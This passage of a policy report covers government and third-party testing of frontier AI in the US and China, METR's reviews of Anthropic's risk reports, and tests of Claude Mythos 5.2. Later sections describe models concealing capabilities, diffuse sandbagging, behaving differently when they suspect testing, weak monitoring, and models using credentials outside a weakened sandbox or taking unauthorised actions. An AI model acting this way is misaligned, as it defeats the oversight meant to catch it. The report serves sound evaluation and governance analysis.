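3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a licence or permit requirement. The government gets access before other partners, which fits the White House's September request that companies keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished testing them.

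Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the agencies completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not cross the threshold. Other parts of the government test for some of the other risks. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. A home government is unusually well placed to run such tests because a private tester could hardly check whether a model's advice about a warhead was right.

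Keeping the hacking threshold secret makes sense because publishing it could reveal what American agencies can do, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. That would make errors less likely but would do little to reassure Beijing, since these centres work for the Pentagon.

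### Auditors by 31 December

The White House also wants companies to hire their own outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president that covers technical controls, internal monitoring, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it "morally binding" and adds that federal legislation could follow.

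In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

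The auditors could therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could do well in an audit by choosing easy ones. The accord still gives outsiders a role inside all six companies, which the executive order does not. The value of that role will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

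The most detailed American proposal for compulsory government testing comes from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to the testing. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, even because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

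*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviews the blueprint line by line. Khan's main criticism is that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity allowed, and weakest when CAISI was busiest.

Suppose the law allowed 30 days and CAISI had two teams that each needed three weeks per model, about as long as CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2 after its weights came out. If three models arrived on the same day, the teams would finish two by day 21 and have nine days left for the third, which the developer could then release before testing was finished. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026. CAISI could meet the deadline by testing each model less thoroughly, but it would then learn less about each one.

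The rule also gives developers little reason to answer CAISI's questions quickly. Slow answers make a missed deadline more likely, and the developer then gets permission automatically. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would give developers a reason to help the testers finish, and perhaps to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. But an underfunded agency could then hold up harmless products. Carvao reports that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, has warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington".

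Even an evaluation completed on time would only provide a warning. The blueprint relies on bad publicity and liability for severe harm to make developers act on it. That may work for a model that helps with fraud, but suing a developer would come too late if its model had already helped someone cause an epidemic.

Other proposals are stricter about release. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over information including the weights and training data before deployment, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The penalty for noncompliance would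 be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Over a year, that minimum would be less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which is very little time to hire a kind of team that hardly any part of government has.

House proposals rely more on private verifiers. A June draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and require large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that CAISI would oversee private audits and that the government could not veto a release.

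The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license these verifiers and revoke the licence of any that approved inadequate protections. The bill would apply only to models above a compute threshold, which officials could raise but not lower, so it would miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

### A larger CAISI and the entrenchment charge

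All the proposals that rely on CAISI would need it to grow. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes 34 new posts for AI work at NIST and a 54% cut to NIST's total budget. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything in the AI Action Plan, and that about $26 million would cover only basic evaluations and standards. The administration prepared its request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly AI models' hacking ability was improving.

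The argument for spending more on testing is that the government can otherwise be caught unprepared by a new model. When Mythos appeared, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting, and weeks later CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, still had no access to the model. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

Some of the money would go toward security. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, calls for 80 to 150 technical staff and a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips that could withstand attacks by foreign states. Without such a cluster, even a large staff could not safely run tests that need a closed model's weights.

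Critics worry that compulsory testing would entrench the leading companies. Khan compares an evaluation requirement to a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether it would entrench them depends on who pays for the tests and where the threshold is. The FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed assessments for developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A company that large can afford a test, especially if the government runs it.

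The more convincing worry is about who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed measure of this yet. A company that helped design one could focus it on dangers its own products handle well, and competitors would then have to meet that standard.

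A larger CAISI could reduce this problem because its own experts could write the tests and treat the companies' suggestions as advice. But many of the people who can do that work come from the companies, and CAISI will struggle to hire them if the White House removes people for having worked at a company it disfavors. Rules that keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a few years would be a better safeguard.

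### China's tests for public chatbots

China already requires an assessment, but it mostly tests for different things. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government if the service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". That probably covers most popular chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the registry.

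China's cyber security standards committee set out what such an assessment involves in a technical standard issued in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, business misconduct and violations of individual rights. The provider, or a firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer.

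China's system is stricter than anything the American government requires, because it has a pass mark and a regulator that can keep a service from the public. It tests propensity and safeguards, mainly in the model's responses, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. The standard also warns providers about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it does not set a comparable test for those dangers.

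The rules also apply to services inside China, so they do little for a hospital in Brazil that downloads the weights of a Chinese model and wants to know whether criminals could use the same model to attack its network.

### Chinese laboratories and CnAISDA

Chinese officials recognise the more extreme risks. In September 2025 the standards committee and China's national cyber emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and adds a system for grading risks. According to Asia Society, however, China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models for these risks.

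The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is a network, not an agency. Its members include Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its founders did not set it up to test models itself, and Asia Society described it the same way in July 2026, but several members do run tests.

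The Shanghai laboratory has published some of the most relevant work. In July 2025, it worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to release a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. When the laboratory applied it to Chinese and American models, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

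The hacking result is now badly out of date because Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack a year later. But the study shows that Chinese researchers can examine the same dangers as British and American testers and publish findings about both Chinese and American models. They appear to lack CAISI's close working relationships with developers and the means to test models under classified conditions. They also cannot order a company to delay a release.

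### Open weights and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China may soon need more of this testing because its policy on open weights is changing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support for treating models differently according to their capabilities. Under a proposal from the legal scholar Chen Bing, developers could release basic models after a simple filing. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that affect national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

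As of August 2026 none of this was law, though officials had already discussed limits with leading developers. If it becomes law, China will need an evaluator to decide which models belong in which tier. It currently lacks one, and testing chatbot answers is not enough to make that decision.

A tiered policy could improve China's own oversight but weaken foreign oversight. If China's best models stay closed, British and American testers will need permission from a Chinese company, and probably from Beijing, to test them. Chinese developers would also lose some trust under the policy. A product director at Zhipu said in 2025 that the company had to release its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service.

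China still has strong reasons to keep many models open. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, and releasing a model's weights lets developers around the world improve it. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the models. Chinese banks and ministries can run the models offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off.

Open models also support China's diplomacy. WAICO, the international organisation China launched in July 2026, is based in Shanghai and aims to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main benefit and compare WAICO to the development bank China founded a decade ago. One Chinese law professor argues that countries that use Chinese open models will come to accept Chinese technical standards, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

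WAICO could help its members test these models, which many of them could not afford to do alone. So far it has emphasized distributing the technology. If WAICO starts publishing safety results, its members should check who ran the tests, because its host country also built many of the models.

### Who knows, who decides and who publishes

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who can test a model rarely have the authority to stop its release.

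| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Developers, CAISI, the NSA for hacking and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Developers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Authority | The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, but no agency has a general power to block a release after a bad test | The CAC can keep a service from the Chinese public, and other ministries control trade and security |
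| Main government tests of home models | Hacking, nuclear risks and weaknesses in safeguards, mostly by agreement with developers | Chatbot answers, by law |
| What others can read | CAISI's detailed reports on Chinese models, but not the classified threshold | The rules and lists of registered services, plus some laboratories' research, but not each service's results |

Foreigners would most like to have a detailed public report by each country's government testers on the dangerous capabilities of its newest models, but neither country provides one. American testers probably have the better evidence, but they keep much of it private. Foreigners would learn little about those dangers from China's compulsory tests even if the government published every result.

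### Testing one's own industry and a rival's

Both governments want their own companies to win. The administration's request for more CAISI money lists "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among its goals, according to the House Science Committee. In China, the head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

A tester with this conflict can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose CAISI found ten serious flaws in an American model and ten in a Chinese one, told the American company privately, and published a report on the Chinese model. Every number would be correct, but readers would think the Chinese model was much worse. Private reports are reasonable because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. CAISI could publish the American results once the developer had fixed the flaws, and use the same tests and format for both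 countries.

Self-interest also gives both governments a reason to test domestic models accurately. If an American model can break into banks, American banks are likely to be among the first victims, and Chinese banks face the same risk from Chinese models. This makes each government more likely to assess its own models honestly, but it does not guarantee that it will share the results.

American and Chinese testers could start building trust by testing a model that both already have. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could agree on a set of tests, run them separately on GLM-5.2 and publish their scores on the same day, without either country handing over anything secret. Similar scores would show that each side could run the tests competently, and any differences would show them where their methods differed.

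Closed models are harder to test across borders. Each country could run the other's tests on its own models, but the other would have to trust the reported scores. Chinese researchers have argued that proper safety testing requires access to the model, but Washington can easily see that as an attempt to obtain American technology. A neutral country could run the tests instead, but in September the White House was reluctant to let even Britain test first.

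Hacking is a poor first subject for an exchange between the two governments because they hack each other and do not want to reveal what they can do. Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier, since neither government wants terrorists or other countries to get such weapons with a chatbot's help. The tests for nuclear risk are highly secret, so an exchange would probably have to start with general methods and with what level of model ability should cause alarm.

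The two governments would also need suitable people to talk to each other. Mainly diplomats and security officials took part in their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026, but American agencies still have no obvious Chinese counterpart. American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

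In the meantime, other countries can make some use of the existing results by giving more weight to findings that are awkward for the tester's own side, such as CAISI's finding on DeepSeek's lower costs or the Shanghai laboratory's finding on biological risks.

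## A private evaluator's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what developers write about the dangers of their own products. It has no national AI industry to promote. During 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It based the misalignment review it published in October on a single document, though by then some of its staff also had desks at Anthropic. In November it published its most detailed findings about the company, but not most of the evidence behind them.

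### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of the dangers from the models the company had in mid-July. It has a long section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2.

A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it can do serious harm unnoticed, has some tendency to do so, and gets past the company's defences. Anthropic argued that each of these was improbable. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning skill at acting without being noticed. It expected little harm from the misbehaviour it already knew about, and thought it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned in all settings without anyone having noticed. It also expected its monitoring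 and other safeguards to block many of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Four kinds of evidence supported the claim about unnoticed misalignment. Earlier Anthropic models had not turned out to have such misalignment. Researchers had tried to design training processes that would produce misalignment, and had learned from the results. Anthropic had also examined how it trained the models in question and tested their alignment.

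Layers of argument like these help most when they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has a 10% chance of being wrong about its models' abilities, a 10% chance of being wrong about their tendencies, and a 10% chance that its defences fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three happening is 0.1%. But a model that was good at concealment could look weak in a capability test, behave well in an alignment test and slip past a monitor. Because all three layers would then fail for the same reason, the true figure could be close to 10%. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, listing among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

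### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's job was to judge whether this argument held up. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves for this review.

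Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

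METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different danger. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

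A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, but the October agreement will not last long. A company with strong monitoring can cite it again when its next model is more capable, but reassurance based mainly on a model's limited ability to do damage disappears as models improve. About ten days after the mid-July date that Anthropic's assessment covered, UK AISI had an accident in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. The developers' filters were off and the monitoring was AISI's, so the accident provides little evidence about Anthropic's own defences, but it supports METR's decision not to rely much on the model's good behaviour.

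### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

How long that comfort lasts depends on how fast the models are improving, which METR also studied. AI could speed up AI research so much that new abilities arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

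METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that they might have crossed it.

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though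 they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relied on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

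METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time it once took to make one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR was substantially uncertain about this share as well.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair short version, but it omits the wide range of uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

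Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore could not fully check METR's estimate. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and could tell readers that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.

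Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety reason for this. If the evidence shows how to use AI to build better AI, publishing it could worsen the danger that METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies publish a redacted version of an audit but give the full version to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redactions were reasonable without making the confidential information public.

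### Five requirements and how METR met them

METR wrote all of these reviews, yet they differed a lot in quality, so its reputation is not enough to judge any one of them by. In 2025 Stosz and colleagues set out AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation. The standard and METR's experience together suggest five things an evaluator needs, and an outsider can ask a simple question about each.

| What an evaluator needs | A question an outsider can ask | October misalignment review | November acceleration assessment |
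|---|---|---|---|
| Enough access, computing power and time | Could the evaluator have found a serious problem that the company had not written down? | Hardly, since it worked only from the company's internal report | Partly, with eleven weeks, interviews, internal data and free tokens |
| Competence | Has the evaluator caught the company's mistakes before? | Yes, including the miscounted survey answer | Yes, and it also produced its own estimate |
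| Freedom to choose methods and publish | Could the company stop or cut the publication, and would readers know? | The company could veto or redact the review, but did neither | The company redacted most of the key evidence, and readers know |
| Disclosed funding and conflicts | Can a stranger find out who supports the evaluator and how close its staff are to the company? | Largely, though the ties themselves are a problem | Largely, and it took no payment |
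| Protection of secrets | Does the evaluator report its own security failures? | Yes, it had disclosed two near misses in August | Yes, for the same reason |

The October review is weakest on access. The reviewers could spot weak arguments in what Anthropic had written, but they could not have seen an incident that Anthropic had missed or left out. METR recognised this limit early. It said the practices used in a 2025 review of another Anthropic report would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

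The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have learned that it existed. When a company holds a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it allows, so a series of mild reviews is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. After Anthropic commented on the October draft, METR changed some wording and improved a point of method, but did not change its conclusions.

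METR has a good way of showing how a developer responds to criticism. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It did the same in May. Readers can compare the reviews to see what Anthropic fixed after an outsider complained. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic's first attempt would have looked better than it was.

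METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. An evaluator that reports no incidents is not necessarily more secure, since it may have had some it didn't notice.

### What each level of access reveals

Even an independent, skilled evaluator can still be unable to answer the question it cares about. For example, in August Anthropic discussed a danger it calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model might do its safety research slightly worse than it could across so many small tasks that no single failure stands out.

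With black-box access, an evaluator can set the model research problems and mark its answers, but cannot tell from a bad answer whether the model was unable to do better or was holding back. The developer can help without handing over the weights by switching off its filters, showing the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or letting the evaluator train the model further. Further training is particularly useful because if a handful of correct examples makes the model much better at a task, it probably had most of the ability already.

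White-box access lets the evaluator search the network for internal activity associated with deception, or with suspicion of being tested, then suppress that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are promising but immature, and failing to find signs of deception does not prove there is no deception. Examining a model's weights also doesn't show what the company does with the model.

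In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company. They can compare a model's test results with its everyday work, read the monitoring system's logs, and ask an engineer what happened after an alarm went off. This is the best way to find organisational problems, such as a monitor that works well but whose warnings nobody reads. Embedded assessment does not automatically include white-box access. METR's acceleration study, for example, drew on interviews and company data, neither of which requires access to the weights.

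Open-weight models have the opposite gap, because downloading one gives testers full access to the finished model but tells them very little about the company that made it. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking anyone, but it could not see how Z.ai used the model internally before release.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments to catch what testers miss through an external interface. They favour working on site partly for security, since a company can show visitors in a guarded room material it would never send over the internet.

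Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, but the November redactions show that this protects METR's conclusions much better than its evidence.

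Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators are better than one, because they can cover different dangers and a company will find it harder to quietly drop them all.

METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, so putting six people into each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September would take roughly its whole staff.

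### METR's ties to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) calls the comparison indefensible. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, who work for a government that can punish it, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave.

Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which the companies otherwise sell. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that the charitable funder Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in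 Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

The point about power seems right to me­thodical readers of either camp, since METR has no legal authority over Anthropic at all.

The charge about independence is harder to settle. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including the one about the early-warning threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November. That may be because the models were safe enough each time. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model worth billions of dollars.

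Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standard reasonably well but the operational one less well, because it needs access to unreleased models and internal data to do this work. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it access and tokens. Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it also makes METR rely more on the industry's goodwill.

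Working inside a company can make the problem worse even for people with real authority. In 2009 the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks and found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. People who work together for years tend to start seeing things the same way. Rotating staff between companies would help, though a new evaluator needs months to learn how a company works.

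*Payment* is a more familiar problem. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan later tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

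Misalignment is much harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking audits would be harder for AI, but random assignment and a central fund would carry over well. AI companies could pay a levy, and a public body could use it to pay whichever auditor it assigned. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing. The waiting period would make auditors harder to find, because so few people can do this work.

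None of this stops a company from withdrawing access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could leave without the public finding out. That option probably made the companies easier to recruit and was a sensible concession for a first attempt, but it would be a bad rule for a permanent system. A contract could instead fix the length of the access, require notice before it ends and let the evaluator announce that it has ended, so that a company could still leave but people would ask why.

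### Private auditors and public authority

A law could make access compulsory, which raises the question of whether the auditors should work for the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, under a public overseer. Its model for the overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects audit firms rather than auditing companies itself, and it can fine the firms or bar them from the work. The proposed AI overseer would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

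The paper grades audits by how much confidence they deserve, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. AAL-4 would rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's October review probably belongs at AAL-1 at most. The November assessment had the access of a higher level but covered only one danger. Three employees of METR, a likely auditor, contributed to the paper and so helped write the proposed rules for auditing.

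The main arguments for private auditors are that they can pay higher salaries than a ministry, can grow faster, and may be freer to publish. The White House does not have the direct control over a nonprofit in Berkeley that it used over CAISI in 2026.

Those who favour government testers argue that some tests, such as the Energy Department's nuclear tests, need classified knowledge that private auditors lack. A government can also compel a company to give access. METR cannot, which is one of Gyges' lesser objections to Anthropic's arrangement. A government could require access, run the classified tests itself and leave the rest to accredited auditors. But it would need its own experts to check the auditors' work, and private auditing is supposed to make up for a shortage of those experts.

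Private auditing also covers only part of the frontier. All five companies that METR lists as partners are American, and a Chinese developer has little reason to host evaluators from a California nonprofit. METR has some standing abroad because it works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. But embedded assessment of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would need either a Chinese evaluator trusted abroad or an agreement between governments, and no such agreement exists.

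### Audits in American state law

American states have been more willing than Congress to regulate frontier developers, but they have moved slowly on audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside evaluators, but not to have an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

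Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits. This would address one of the weaknesses Gyges finds in METR's position, because the audits would be a legal duty that a company could not end by withdrawing an invitation. The bill's effect will depend on details such as who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor can see more than the documents the company prepares. A strict annual requirement would still produce only something like METR's October review each year if an auditor could meet it by reading one internal report.

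Much can also change between annual audits. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about two. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that a major release or a serious incident trigger a new review. An auditor who had approved Anthropic's defences because its models were too weak to defeat them would then have to reassess the defences for each much stronger model.

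Federal law may override the states before they have had long to try any of this. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and pointed to the company's support for SB 53.

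## Testing Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that suspects it is being tested

When METR agreed in October that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, it relied more on their limited abilities than on their good behaviour. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did well in several tests of behaviour, but it suspected more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. Testers therefore have to ask whether it would have behaved as well without that suspicion.

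### The tests of November and December

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2's sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July accident. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's warning that the new model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which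 makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

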